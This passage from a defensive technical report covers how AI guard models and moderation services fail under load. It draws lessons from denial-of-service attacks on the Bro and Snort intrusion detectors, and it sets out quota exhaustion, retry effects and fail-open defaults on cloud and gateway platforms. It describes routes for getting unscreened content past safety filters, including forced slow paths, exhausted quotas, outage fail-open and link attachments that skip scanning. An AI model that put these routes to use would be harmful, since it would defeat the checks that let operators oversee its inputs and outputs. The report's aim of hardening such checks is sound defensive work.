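The service rate is the number of checks the guard can finish per second when constantly busy. The time in the formula includes both waiting and the check itself. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that checks vary randomly in length. Under the same assumptions, the share of requests that take longer than *t* seconds is *e*^(−(service rate − arrival rate) × *t*). The table applies both formulas to a guard that receives eight requests a second.

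| Service rate | Mean time | Requests that take over 2 s | Requests that take over 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a second | 0.5 s | 2% | Almost none |
| 9 a second | 1 s | 14% | Almost none |
| 8.5 a second | 2 s | 37% | 0.7% |
| 8.1 a second | 10 s | 82% | 37% |
| 8 a second or fewer | Grows without limit | Eventually all | Eventually all |

A 15% fall in capacity, from 10 checks a second to 8.5, raises the mean time from 0.5 seconds to 2. With a two-second timeout, more than a third of all requests would then fail, including requests from people who sent nothing unusual.

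A small share of slow requests can cause such a fall. At a capacity of 10 checks a second, an ordinary check takes 0.1 seconds on average. If slightly under 1% of requests take two seconds each, the average rises to 0.118 seconds and the capacity drops to 8.5 checks a second. At this traffic, one slow request arrives about every 13 seconds. The real delay would be worse than the table suggests, because mixing a few very long checks with many short ones produces more variation than the formula assumes. A version of the formula that allows for this gives a mean time of about four seconds.

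Modern servers reduce this effect with continuous batching, which means handling many requests at once and admitting a new one whenever another finishes. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested an eight-billion-parameter model that could serve 16 requests together. Even when half to three-quarters of the requests were designed to produce very long outputs, other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token, and each later token took about 7% longer. They conclude that attacks of this type mostly slow down the attacker's own request.

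The experiment used a general-purpose model, but the result should also apply to a guard that runs on the same kind of server. A guard that outputs only a label gives its verdict in the first token, so slow requests running alongside it would hardly matter. A guard that takes four seconds to write 200 tokens would take 4.3 seconds with a 7% slowdown. Neither delay would trigger a ten-second timeout.

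This protection lasts only while the server has free places and free memory. Once either runs out, new requests wait for running ones to finish. The average number of places that slow requests occupy is their arrival rate multiplied by how long each one runs. If an 80-second request arrives every five seconds, these requests alone need 16 places, all that the server in this test had. If the program cancels each one after ten seconds, they need two.

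## What happened when attackers overloaded network intrusion detection systems?

A network intrusion detection system searches an organisation's network traffic for signs of an attack. It has to keep pace with the traffic, so one slow check delays those behind it, as in a shared guard model. Between 1998 and 2006, researchers showed that a sender could deliberately cause such a backlog with less bandwidth than a dial-up modem uses, and that other attacks could then pass unnoticed.

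### Watching a copy or standing in the path

Data crosses a network in small pieces called packets, usually no more than 1,500 bytes each. A passive detector receives a copy of each packet while the original travels on to its destination. If it recognises an attack, it raises an alarm, often after the packet has arrived. An inline detector sits on the path, so a packet gets through only if the detector forwards it. Vendors call an inline detector an intrusion prevention system because it can drop packets as well as report them.

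Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that a passive detector is "inherently fail-open". A firewall controls access to the network, so its maker can design it to block all traffic when it crashes. A passive detector doesn't control access, so if an attacker crashes it or uses up its memory or processor time, the network keeps running and the attacker can proceed as if the detector weren't there.

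An operator could try to get around this by cutting the network's connection whenever the detector stops sending a regular "still running" signal. But the network would then depend on the detector as it does on an inline one, and an overloaded detector may keep sending the signal while falling further behind. Some passive detectors can also close suspicious connections or change a router's filters, but only while they are working. Ptacek and Newsham warned that an attacker can trick such a detector into acting against legitimate users.

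Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial detectors and found all four vulnerable to each of three kinds of attack. Two of these exploit differences between what the detector reads and what the destination accepts. For example, the destination may discard a damaged packet that the detector treats as valid, so the two reconstruct different messages. A guard model has a similar weakness if the text it reads differs from the text the main model receives.

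The third kind exhausts the detector's resources. Ptacek and Newsham thought that developers could easily fix any one bug that crashes a detector but would find it hard to catch them all. They saw no easy solution to exhaustion, because an attacker can use up a detector's resources at many points.

An AI service can also run its guard passively, sending it a copy of the conversation and starting to answer without waiting for the verdict. The guard can then raise an alarm but can't stop the reply in time. If the guard fails, it fails open, whatever the error-handling code does.

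### Average cost and worst-case cost

Programmers often choose an algorithm for its speed on typical input, but some algorithms that are fast on almost all inputs are extremely slow on a few unusual ones. The hash table, one of the most common ways to store data, is a standard example.

A hash table works like a cabinet of numbered drawers. The program applies a formula to each item to get a drawer number and puts the item in that drawer. To check whether an item is already stored, it applies the formula again and searches only that drawer. If there are as many drawers as items and the items are spread evenly, each search takes about one comparison, even with 65,536 items.

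If every item lands in the same drawer, the program has to compare each new item with all the earlier ones. Storing *n* items then takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 2.1 billion for 65,536 items. Doubling the number of items normally doubles the work, but here it quadruples it.

With random items and *b* drawers, the chance that all *n* items land in the same drawer is (1/*b*)^(*n* − 1), which is practically zero. But a sender who knows the formula that assigns items to drawers can choose items that share one. Similarly, a safety filter's accidental failure rate doesn't limit what an attacker can do to it.

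### Overloading Bro with a trickle of packets

In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) tried this kind of attack on several programs, including Bro, an open-source intrusion detector now called Zeek. They targeted Bro's port-scan detector. In a port scan, someone tries many of a computer's numbered entry points, or ports, to see which ones respond. Bro recorded each combination of sender and port in a hash table using a simple, publicly known formula, so the researchers could compute 65,536 packets that would all go into the same slot of the table.

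In the first test, Bro processed stored packets at its own speed. It took 0.86 minutes for 65,536 random packets and 44.5 minutes for the same number of packets chosen for the attack. Its speed fell from about 1,200 packets a second to 24, and it spent 98% of the longer run on the hash table.

The researchers then sent the packets over a live connection. Bro began to lose packets within 30 seconds at 160 kilobits a second, and within seven minutes at 16 kilobits a second, which is well below the speed of a dial-up modem. Over a whole run, it lost 78% of packets at the higher speed and 31% at the lower speed. The loss at the lower speed rose to 71% when the researchers repeated the packets that took the most processing.

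Bro lost packets in waves. Packets waited in an operating system queue, and when it filled up, the system discarded nearly everything that arrived until Bro had worked through the backlog. The cycle then repeated with longer delays, because the overloaded part of Bro's hash table held more items. The 71% average loss therefore included periods when Bro received almost nothing.

Crosby and Wallach tested Bro on an otherwise idle network, so the lost packets were their own. They inferred that Bro would miss a real attack sent at the same time. This is likely given how the queue works, but they didn't send one. They also ran only the port-scan detector and shortened one of Bro's timers from five minutes to 30 seconds to save time. They expected a normal installation to perform worse, because it does more work and its queues would grow longer.

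The same weakness did much less damage in other programs. Squid, which stores copies of web pages, took 14.57 minutes to load a set of addresses chosen to exploit it and 10.55 minutes to load a random set, a delay of under two milliseconds per request. Apache, a web server, accepted at most 100 header fields per request, and that limit kept the input too small for the quadratic growth to matter.

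Crosby and Wallach recommended universal hashing, a technique from 1979 in which the program picks its formula at random when it starts and keeps the choice secret. Some items still share a drawer, but a sender can no longer predict which ones. On short items read from main memory, their version processed 33 MB a second, compared with 50 MB for the simplest possible formula. Switching the programming language Perl to a universal hash function changed the running time of two test programs by at most 10% in either direction.

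Another program in the study, Dan Bernstein's DNS cache, stores the network addresses of websites. To limit its work, it stopped searching after 100 items and acted as if the address were not stored. This is safe for a cache because the program can look the address up again, but a filter that gives up has no second source to check.

Universal hashing also did not change Bro's ordinary capacity. Random packets arriving at 1,200 a second, or 400 kilobits a second, were enough to occupy it fully and would have used up 4 GB of memory in under two hours. The fix would have raised the bandwidth needed to overload this test machine about 25 times, from 16 to 400 kilobits a second.

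### Driving Snort's rule matching to its worst case

Smith, Estan and Jha (2006), in *Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS*, checked whether real attacks got past an overloaded detector. They studied Snort, an open-source detector that compares packets with a list of rules. A rule may require several pieces of text in a certain order, and each piece may occur at several places in the packet. Snort used backtracking, which means it tried combinations of places until one satisfied the whole rule or none were left.

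Suppose a rule for letters looks for "invoice", then "payment", then "overdue", then "lawyer". A letter contains "invoice" ten times, then "payment" ten times, then "overdue" ten times, and never contains "lawyer". The program makes 1,111 searches: one for "invoice", ten for "payment" (one after each "invoice"), 100 for "overdue" and 1,000 for "lawyer". All 1,000 searches for "lawyer" fail, and they start from only ten different places.

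Memoization fixes this by storing the result of a calculation so that the program needn't repeat it. If the program records the places from which a search has already failed, it needs only ten searches for each of the last three words, or 31 in total, and reaches the same answer. In general, if a rule has *k* such steps and the packet is *n* bytes long, backtracking can take work proportional to *n*^*k*, while with memoization the work grows with *n*² at most.

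For *k* = 4, doubling *n* multiplies the work by 16. Snort joined consecutive packets before checking them so that attackers couldn't hide an attack by splitting it, but this also made Snort easier to overload. When Smith and colleagues let Snort join two of their packets, the processing time per byte rose almost 16-fold.

About 8% of the more than 3,800 rules were vulnerable to some degree. The researchers built packets to attack seven of them and compared the processing time with Snort's average of 20.6 seconds per gigabyte on recorded university traffic. The table gives the time as a multiple of that average.

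| Type of traffic the rule covers | Original Snort | With memoization | With memoization and refinements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail delivery, first rule | 1,500,000× | 106× | 6.1× |
| Oracle databases | 302,000× | 178× | 8.5× |
| IRC chat | 95,000× | 57× | 4.3× |
| Windows networking (NetBIOS) | 17,000× | 2,780× | 5.9× |
| Mail delivery, second rule | 8,500× | 249× | 8.0× |
| Mail reading (IMAP) | 4,300× | 87× | 4.5× |
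| Microsoft databases | 880× | 35× | 6.8× |

Memoization alone removed most of the slowdown in every row, but it left the NetBIOS packets almost 2,800 times slower than average. The refinements helped most with those packets. One splits a rule into independent parts, so that a failure in the last part doesn't send the program back to the first. Another skips a search if an earlier one, starting nearer the beginning of the packet, has already covered the same text. Together, memoization and the refinements increased Snort's memory use by less than 0.1% and did not change which packets matched a rule.

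In the live test, Snort monitored a small network through a shared hub, with 10 megabits a second of ordinary traffic running on it. The researchers started a copy of a known attack, the Nimda worm, every second for five minutes and counted how many of the 300 copies Snort reported.

| Traffic sent to slow Snort down | Copies detected, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
| 0.4 kilobits a second | 220 |
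| 1.6 kilobits a second | 6 |
| 2.4 kilobits a second | 4 |
| 4.0 kilobits a second | 0 |
| 4.0 kilobits a second, with memoization and refinements | 300 |

The traffic used to slow Snort ran at 4 kilobits a second, 0.04% of the background traffic. A single burst at the start of the five minutes also hid all 300 copies, because Snort was still working on the burst when the test ended. Apart from heavy processor use and an occasional port-scan warning, Snort showed no sign of trouble, so someone reading only the alerts would have seen little difference from a quiet network.

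Smith and colleagues tested one version of Snort on one computer, using rules that were among the worst affected, so their figures show what an attacker could achieve, not how a typical rule behaves. The Snort developers confirmed the problem and adopted the repair. GCVE's *CVE-2006-6931* (2007) lists versions before 2.6.1 as affected.

The paper's appendix describes a second problem that memoization doesn't solve. Snort first runs a quick search for the longest fixed phrase from each rule and checks a rule in full only if that phrase is present. In the repaired Snort, a mail packet in ordinary traffic triggers about three full checks. A packet stuffed with such phrases triggered 230 and took 14 times as long per byte, and packets aimed at the Oracle rules took about 1,000 times as long.

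Smith and colleagues believe that nobody can remove this problem without changing what the rules mean. The quick search saves time because most legitimate packets contain none of the phrases. The rules have to be complex to avoid false alarms. The researchers built most of their attack packets by hand or with simple tools, so a determined attacker might do worse damage.

### Time limits that skip the rest of a check

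An obvious way to handle packets that take too long to inspect is to stop inspecting them. Cisco, which now owns Snort and builds it into its firewalls, offers two such limits. With the first, Snort stops inspecting a packet after spending more than a set amount of time on it. No rule can then raise an alarm about the packet or drop it, and Cisco's *Packet latency thresholding* warns that "uninspected packets could contain attacks".

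Cisco's *Latency-Based Performance Settings* says this limit is off by default, with a threshold of 256 microseconds if an administrator turns it on. Snort checks the timer only before the first rule and after each rule, so it can't interrupt a running rule. If a rule took seconds on one packet, as in the 2006 experiment, it would run to the end, and Snort would skip only the remaining rules. The limit is better suited to the second problem, in which many rules each take a little time.

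Under the other limit, Snort suspends a group of related rules for a while if the group takes too long on several packets in a row. Cisco's values for custom settings are a time limit of 512 microseconds, three slow packets in a row, and a suspension of 10. Cisco doesn't give a unit for the 10, but the documentation for Snort 2.9, an older version, used seconds. Cisco recommends leaving these settings to its rule updates.

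Suspending rules affects everyone's traffic. If the suspension time is in seconds, three slow packets that together take about 1.5 milliseconds to process could turn off a group of rules for ten seconds, and any attack that those rules would have caught could pass in that time, whoever sent it. This is harder on a busy network, because one packet that the group handles quickly resets the count. Snort left no record of the gap when it was blinded in 2006, but according to Cisco's *Rule latency thresholding*, it now records an event when it suspends rules and another when it restores them, so an administrator can see when they were off.

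### Suricata's policies for each kind of failure

Suricata, another open-source detector, can run passively or inline, and lets the operator choose what happens when it can't inspect traffic normally. Suricata's *Exception Policies* covers six such situations. In four, Suricata has reached a memory limit for tracking connections, following the state of a conversation, putting the conversation's data back in order, or rejoining packet fragments. In the fifth, a parser, the code that interprets a format such as a web request, reports an error. In the sixth, the connection was already under way when Suricata first saw it.

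| Policy | What happens to the traffic | What Suricata still inspects |
|---|---|---|
| drop-flow | Drops the packet and the rest of its connection | Nothing more on that connection |
| drop-packet | Drops that packet only | Later packets |
| reject, rejectboth | As drop-flow, and notifies the sender or both ends | Nothing more on that connection |
| ignore | Takes no special action | Whatever it still can |
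| pass-packet | Lets that packet through | Tracks the connection, but doesn't compare that packet with the rules |
| pass-flow | Lets the whole connection through | Parses and logs it, but doesn't compare its contents with the rules |
| bypass | Lets the whole connection through | Nothing more |

The options in the last four rows all fail open, but they differ in what they record. "Pass-flow" leaves a log of what went through, while "bypass" leaves no further record of the contents. An AI service could similarly store any request that its guard failed to check, so that someone can check it later.

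By default, an inline Suricata now responds to an exception by dropping the connection, or only the packet if it can't apply the policy to the whole connection. A passive Suricata ignores the exception, since it can't drop anything. Version 6 ignored exceptions in both modes, and version 7.0 changed the inline default. Packages can override that default. According to *Suricata 7.0.0 Package Update for DEVEL Snapshots*, a post on the forum of the firewall company Netgate, its package for the pfSense firewall sets the new policies to "ignore". Someone who installed that package and read only Suricata's own manual would expect it to fail closed, but it would fail open.

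A separate setting for each situation is useful because the situations affect different people. Dropping a connection that causes a parser error mainly hurts the person who caused it. But all connections share the memory limits, so an attacker who fills the memory can make Suricata drop other people's packets too. An operator might reasonably fail closed on parser errors but be more careful about doing so when memory runs out.

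One policy can also trigger another. If Suricata drops a packet at a memory limit, it may then apply its policy for connections joined midway to the rest of that connection. Suricata's log names the exception and the policy it applied to each connection, and developers can simulate the failures. If the operator enables no exception policy, though, Suricata doesn't keep statistics on how often these failures occur.

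None of these settings helps if the whole machine loses power or its software stops running. Some inline devices therefore have a hardware bypass, a switch in the network card that joins the incoming and outgoing cables directly. Traffic then flows uninspected, as it would if a passive detector failed. Without the bypass, a failed device cuts the connection. A hospital might use the bypass on its main connection but not on the network that holds patient records. If the switch also activates when the software stops responding, an attacker who can freeze the software can get traffic through uninspected.

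### Why the same repair doesn't work on guard models

Memoization helped Snort so much because backtracking repeated the same failed searches. Guard models already reuse their earlier calculations, and the remaining computation depends on the new text, so there is far less repeated work to remove.

An operator can still reduce the computation a guard needs by using a smaller model or shortening its reasoning, but either change can alter its verdicts, so the operator would have to repeat the accuracy tests, including those on long text. Snort's developers could adopt memoization without measuring detection again from scratch because the same packets still matched the same rules.

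Secret randomness, which fixed the problem for hash tables, may also help AI guards a little. Sponge inputs transferred poorly between translation systems, so an attacker who can neither download a guard nor time its answers has less chance of finding its slowest inputs. This protection is weaker than universal hashing, which puts a mathematical limit on the attacker's odds, and it doesn't help if anyone can download the guard's weights.

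Neural guards have one advantage over intrusion detectors, because their maximum processing time is easier to find. Smith and colleagues knew of no general method for finding every slow input to a detector, since each rule and data structure can have its own. The limits on a guard model's input and output largely determine its maximum processing time.

Many operators put a fast check in front of a slower guard, which recreates Snort's second problem. This saves money because the fast check clears most ordinary requests, but someone who sends requests that always look doubtful gets the slow guard every time. If the fast check takes 20 milliseconds, the slow one takes two seconds, and 2% of ordinary requests need both, the average is 60 milliseconds. A request that always needs both takes about 34 times as long. If every request looked doubtful, an operator who had sized the slow guard for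 2% of traffic would need 50 times that capacity. Without it, the operator has to decide in advance which requests to refuse.

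## What happens when a moderation service runs out of quota?

An operator who rents a guard from a cloud provider doesn't run a guard server that users could overload, but users can exhaust the provider's quota. The provider then refuses to check further messages, even short and harmless ones.

### Refill rate and burst size

Providers limit the number of requests, the amount of text or both, and a customer with both limits can reach either one first. In an example from OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a customer can send up to 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute. Twenty requests of 100 tokens each would reach the request limit but use only about 1% of the tokens.

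A provider could simply count requests and reset the counter every minute. A customer could then send two minutes' worth within a few seconds, just before and just after a reset. Many services avoid this with a method called the token bucket. Its "tokens" are credits and have nothing to do with tokens of text. Each request takes a credit out of the bucket, and the service refuses any request that finds the bucket empty. Credits flow back at a steady refill rate until the bucket is full, and the number it holds when full is the burst size:

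credits now = min(burst size, credits left after the last request + refill rate × seconds since then)

Suppose a guard's quota refills at 10 credits a second (600 a minute) and has a burst size of 50. The operator checks a long document in pieces, which takes 45 calls.

| Time | What arrives | Credits available | Calls accepted | Calls refused | Credits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A document, 45 calls | 50 | 45 | 0 | 5 |
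| 1 s | A second document, 45 calls | 15 | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 s | 12 short messages | 20 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 s | A third document, 45 calls | 50 (full) | 45 | 0 | 5 |

The guard rejects two-thirds of the second document, although the customer has sent only 90 calls and the quota is nominally 600 a minute. AWS likewise warns that a sudden burst of InvokeGuardrailChecks calls may fail even when the total is below the limit of 1,500 requests a minute, which works out at 25 a second. It doesn't say how large a burst it allows, so customers have to find out by testing.

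A request that needs more credits than the bucket can hold will never pass, however long the sender waits. This may explain the 25,000-character limit that giulio-leone reported for Amazon's ApplyGuardrail call. AWS counts text in units of up to 1,000 characters, and in many regions its content filter accepts 25 units a second. If the bucket holds one second's worth of units, a text of 26,000 characters can't get through. The limit may have risen since. AWS Fundamentals, a third-party site that lists Amazon's quotas, now gives a maximum input of 1,000 units for the newer content filter.

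### What error 429 can mean

A refused call usually returns status code 429, "too many requests". OpenAI's replies can include a "Retry-After" value, the minimum number of seconds to wait. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting Amazon Bedrock API Error Codes*, 429 means the customer exceeded a quota, whereas 529 means the model is short of capacity.

A 429 error can also have causes that waiting doesn't fix. OpenAI returns one when a customer reaches a spending cap the customer set. In *Moderation API always returns 429*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone got the error after submitting the word "hello". The account had no prepaid credit, and another user replied that OpenAI's free moderation endpoint, its hosted safety filter, works only on funded accounts. The error text was "Too Many Requests" and its code field was empty, so a program couldn't have distinguished this from a temporary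 rate limit.

Limits can also change even when traffic doesn't. In another thread, *Content Moderation API throwing Internal Server Errors*, developers suddenly ran into rate limits, and one concluded that new limits had come with a new moderation model.

### Published quotas

The last column of the table shows how many 200,000-token prompts each service could check in a minute if the customer split them into the largest pieces allowed and sent nothing else.

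| Service | Requests | Text | 200,000-token prompts a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, ApplyGuardrail (May 2026) | 100 a second in nine regions, 25 elsewhere | Content filter: 25 to 200 units a second, by region | 2 to 15 |
| Azure AI Content Safety (possibly 2024) | 1,000 per 10 seconds | 10,000 characters a call | 75 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor (November 2026) | 1,200 a minute | 65,536 tokens a check for most filters | 300 |
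| OpenAI omni-moderation (May 2026) | 250 to 5,000 a minute, by tier | 10,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute, by tier | 0.05 to 2.5 |

The Amazon figures come from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas*, and the limit of 100 calls a second is double the one AWS announced in February 2025. Customers whose messages average more than 2,000 characters reach the text limit of 200 units a second before they reach the call limit. Microsoft also allows an average of 100 calls a second, but it counts them over ten seconds, so a customer can probably send more at once. Its filter that checks replies against source documents allows only 50 calls per ten seconds (Microsoft).

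Microsoft says Azure's free tier also has a monthly allowance of 5,000 text records of up to 1,000 characters each. A customer could use all of it with 500 maximum-length calls, which the rate limit would allow in five seconds.

Google lowers the limit to 600 requests a minute for those that reach Model Armor through another Google Cloud service. All applications in a project share the quota, whichever address the requests come from. Google Cloud notes that a task that would exceed a quota usually fails.

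### Why the guard runs out before the main model

OpenAI sets its moderation and GPT-5 quotas by how much a customer has spent. The table compares the moderation limits in OpenAI's *omni-moderation* with the GPT-5 limits listed under the same tier names in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* (Willison, 2025).

| Tier | Moderation, tokens a minute | GPT-5, tokens a minute | Moderation as a share of GPT-5 |
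|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 500,000 | 2% |
| 2 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 2% |
| 3 | 50,000 | 2,000,000 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 250,000 | 4,000,000 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 500,000 | 40,000,000 | 1.3% |

OpenAI has since replaced these tiers with three new ones, and GPT-6 Astra, its newer flagship, also gets 40 million tokens a minute in the top tier. Amazon's gap is smaller. AWS Fundamentals lists 30 million tokens a minute for Claude Opus 5, while 200 text units a second equal about three million tokens a minute.

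The guard runs out of quota before the main model in every tier, whether it checks the whole conversation at every turn, as a chat model does, or only the new message. If it checks only new messages, then over ten turns of 500 new tokens each it reads 5,000 tokens while the main model reads 27,500. That is 18% of the main model's usage, but the guard's quota is at most 6.3% of the main model's.

In *Rate limits for omni-moderation based on tier?*, a developer spent another $40 on a higher tier to remove a daily cap of 10,000 requests, but kept getting "too many requests" errors because Tier 2 has a limit of 20,000 tokens a minute. The developer complained that even Tier 5 was too small for an app whose users send 32,000 tokens at a time, and the sixteenth such request in a minute would indeed exceed that tier's limit. The endpoint is free, so customers can't simply buy more capacity.

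### One user's documents and everybody's quota

If an operator can make 600 guard calls a minute, with the quota resetting at the start of each minute, and each document needs 45 calls, one per piece, then thirteen documents use 585 calls. The fourteenth gets only 15 of its 45 pieces checked, and every user's checks then fail until the minute ends. One person can upload 14 documents in a few seconds without breaking the rules of a service that allows uploads.

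The order of the calls also matters. If someone uploads 20 documents and the program checks them all in parallel, the quota may run out after 30 of the 45 pieces in each, leaving no document fully checked.

### How retries multiply the load

Many programs automatically repeat a failed call, which is sensible when failures are rare and random. If 1% of guard calls fail, a document that needs 45 calls has a 36% chance of containing at least one unchecked piece. Retrying each failed call once lowers that to about 0.4%.

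When the quota causes the failures, retries add load without adding capacity. Suppose users generate 800 guard calls a minute against the quota of 600, and the program tries each call up to five times. If the provider refuses a share *p* of attempts, a call fails all five with probability *p*⁵. Only 600 of the 800 calls can succeed, so a quarter fail, which makes *p*⁵ = 0.25 and *p* about 0.76. The program then makes 600 / (1 − *p*), or about 2,480, attempts a minute, and 200 calls still fail, the same number as without retries.

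That calculation assumes that refused attempts don't count against the quota. At OpenAI they do, so retries can use up quota that first attempts need, and fewer calls get through.

Developers may not know how many times their application tries a call, because the software library that sends it often retries by itself. Classmethod's test of ApplyGuardrail ran too many calls in parallel and got an error containing "reached max retries: 4", so each failed call had already been tried five times. If an application tries three times on top of such a library, it can make up to 15 attempts. OpenAI advises developers to turn off retries in one of the two layers or count both.

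### What each remedy costs

If one user uploads 20 documents at the start of a minute and other people then send 300 short messages at one call each, together they need 1,200 calls, but the quota is 600.

| Remedy | Documents fully checked in that minute | Short messages checked | What it costs here |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 0 | All 300 messages fail |
| Limit of 100 calls per user | 2 | 300 | 210 calls go unused while 18 documents wait |
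| 300 calls reserved for short messages | 6 | 300 | 14 documents wait |
| Refuse any document that would leave fewer than 150 calls | 10 | 150 | 10 documents and 150 messages refused |
| Backoff only | 13 | 0 | Everyone else waits for the next minute or longer |

Providers set their quotas per project or organisation, so the operator has to enforce limits for individual users. OpenAI recommends such limits, with a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds them. The operator should count guard calls or text rather than uploads, since a limit of 20 uploads a minute would have allowed everything in this example. Per-user limits slow down honest people with a lot to check, and an attacker with six accounts can still use up the 600 calls. They do limit the damage from outside material, because a very long web page uses up only the allowance of the user whose agent opened it.

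Reserving capacity for short messages protects them no matter how many accounts the uploader has, but some of that capacity sits idle in quiet minutes. Operators can also add capacity. AWS lets customers apply for a higher ApplyGuardrail rate, and Google asks customers who need more than the default to contact support. An operator who runs its own guard has to pay for enough hardware to cover the busiest minute. If that minute has five times the average traffic, 80% of the hardware is idle on average.

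Admission control means refusing new work before the moderation service reaches its limit. The program works out how many calls a document needs before starting on it and, if too few remain, tells the user to come back later, so no document ends up partly checked for lack of quota. Someone who floods the service can still cause refusals, and the program needs to know how much quota is left. OpenAI includes this figure with each reply from its main models, but *There are no rate limits headers in response*, a forum post from January 2025, shows a moderation reply without it. When the figure is missing, the operator has to keep its own count, shared between all its servers.

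A stricter approach limits the main model to the rate at which the guard can check tokens. On Tier 5, an operator that checked every token would have to give up almost 99% of its GPT-5 quota.

Exponential backoff means waiting longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. OpenAI and AWS both advise adding a random delay so that programs that failed together don't all retry at once. For quotas that renew every minute, AWS recommends letting the wait grow to one minute. Backoff needs no extra hardware, but it can't help when demand stays above the quota. It also doesn't work well with short timeouts, because a service that waits two seconds for a verdict will give up long before the quota renews.

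### Whether throttling has let traffic through unchecked

No public report seems to describe a deployed service that let unchecked requests through because its moderation quota ran out. The developers in these forum threads complained about failed checks but didn't say what their applications did with the text.

The closest documented behaviour comes from an option in OpenAI's service that returns moderation scores together with the main model's answer. If moderation can't finish, OpenAI's *Moderation* says, the model "still generates normally" and the reply contains an error in place of the scores. The application then has to decide whether to show an unchecked answer. OpenAI tells developers to look at the result first, and most of its sample programs stop on an error, although the Ruby sample prints whatever is returned. OpenAI doesn't list the causes of the error, so it's unclear whether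 an exhausted quota is one of them.

The lack of reports is only weak evidence that this never happens, since operators have little reason to publish such a failure and may not notice it. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics*, AWS counts throttled calls separately and leaves them out of both its call total and its error counts. If AWS throttles 400 of 1,000 guard calls, the operator's dashboard can show 600 calls and no errors. The operator has to set an alarm on the throttling count to find out that 40% of its checks never ran.

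## What do applications do by default when a safety check returns an error?

If an operator doesn't specify what happens when a safety check returns an error, the application follows the default set by the maker of the filter, gateway or library. Several makers document their defaults, which differ widely.

### Cloud platforms that answer without the filter

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, runs its own filter on prompts and replies. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering* (October 2024) and its April 2026 version, *Content filtering overview*.

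When Microsoft's filter fails, the application still gets status code 200, which means success, along with the main model's text. The only sign of the failure is an error entry in the reply with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this entry, but neither page gives a setting that would block the request instead, so customers who want that have to program it themselves. In 2024 Microsoft let customers turn the filters off only with its approval, but an outage had the same effect for any customer. Microsoft doesn't publish the filter's time limit or discuss whether a sender can make the filter exceed it.

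The 2024 page puts the error in a field called `content_filter_result`, and the 2026 page puts it in `content_filter_results`. The older page also used the plural name for ordinary results, so the singular may have been a typo. If so, a program that copied it would look in the wrong field and never find an error. A safer program checks for evidence that the filter ran, instead of only looking for an error. Recent versions of the service can provide this evidence by listing a result for each category, such as hate or violence.

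Google Cloud customers can have Model Armor screen what they send to Gemini models on Google's model platform. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the check and processes the request anyway if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error, or isn't available in the region that handles the request. Google acknowledges that this "can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses". In blocking mode, the platform still reports permission and quota problems. That should keep requests from going through unscreened when the quota runs out, assuming the platform also stops the request when it reports the problem.

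The third condition can be permanent, because every request sent to a region without Model Armor skips the check. If the region has Model Armor but lacks the customer's template (the saved set of filter rules), the request fails with an error instead.

A request that names a template also makes the platform ignore its built-in safety filters, so when Model Armor is down, presumably only the main model's training can stop a harmful request. Customers who apply Model Armor through project-wide "floor settings" can run both sets of filters, and the built-in ones would presumably keep working if Model Armor failed.

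Google's platform gives the application less evidence of screening than Microsoft's does. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the testing-tool maker Promptfoo, points out that a normal answer doesn't prove that screening ran. The platform's replies leave out the results of individual filters, so the operator has to turn on logging to see them.

Both companies sell the model and the filter together. If the filter failed closed, every filter outage would also be a model outage for customers who use it, which is probably why both companies chose to fail open. Google describes its integration as "built for high availability during connection failures".

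### Gateways that refuse

When an application reaches Model Armor through LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, LiteLLM blocks the request by default if Model Armor returns an error. LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor* documents the setting that controls this, `fail_on_error`, which is true unless changed. A customer can therefore change what happens during a Model Armor outage by changing how the application connects to it.

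LiteLLM also blocks documents that it can't submit for scanning, including files over 4 MB, files it can't decode, and attachments that consist only of a link or a file ID. According to LiteLLM, Google recommends links for its model platform, so operators who follow that advice will have those requests blocked. Setting `fail_on_error` to false would stop this blocking, but it would also let every request through during an outage. A narrower setting, `skip_unscannable_attachments`, exempts only attachments whose contents never reach LiteLLM, but a sender can then avoid the scan by sending a link instead of the file.

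Fiddler, a company whose guard connects to LiteLLM, warns that LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 accept `fail_on_error` in the guard's configuration but silently ignore it. According to Fiddler, a second setting, which covers network failures and server errors, blocks requests by default. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard*, which describes another company's guard, also lists blocking as the default when LiteLLM can't reach that guard.

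Until version 0.11.0, if the configuration file didn't set `fail_open`, API7's AISIX gateway let requests through when it couldn't reach the outside filter. It now blocks them with error 422, according to *Guardrail Behavior*, part of its documentation. Customers of the paid edition saw no change, because its control software had always stored an explicit value for `fail_open`.

API7 also warns of a change in the opposite direction. Earlier versions ignored `fail_open` for filters that search for keywords or personal data, because these run inside the gateway and call no outside service. The setting now applies to them when the gateway can't decode the text. A keyword filter that already had `fail_open` set to true will therefore start letting undecodable text through after an upgrade, so operators need to recheck these defaults with each new version.

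AISIX has separate settings for requests and replies. When the main model streams a reply, AISIX holds the text until the filter has checked it. For some filters it holds up to 256 KB, and by default it blocks anything longer. If the operator chooses to release over-long replies instead, AISIX doesn't record that they bypassed the filter, though it does record a bypass when an outside filter times out and the request goes through.

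### Traffic that no error setting covers

These settings apply only to checks the gateway attempts. LiteLLM blocks a PDF it can't decode, but it passes images on without scanning them or returning an error. Its Model Armor check also runs only if the request asks for it or the operator has attached it to the sender's key or team or set `default_on` to true.

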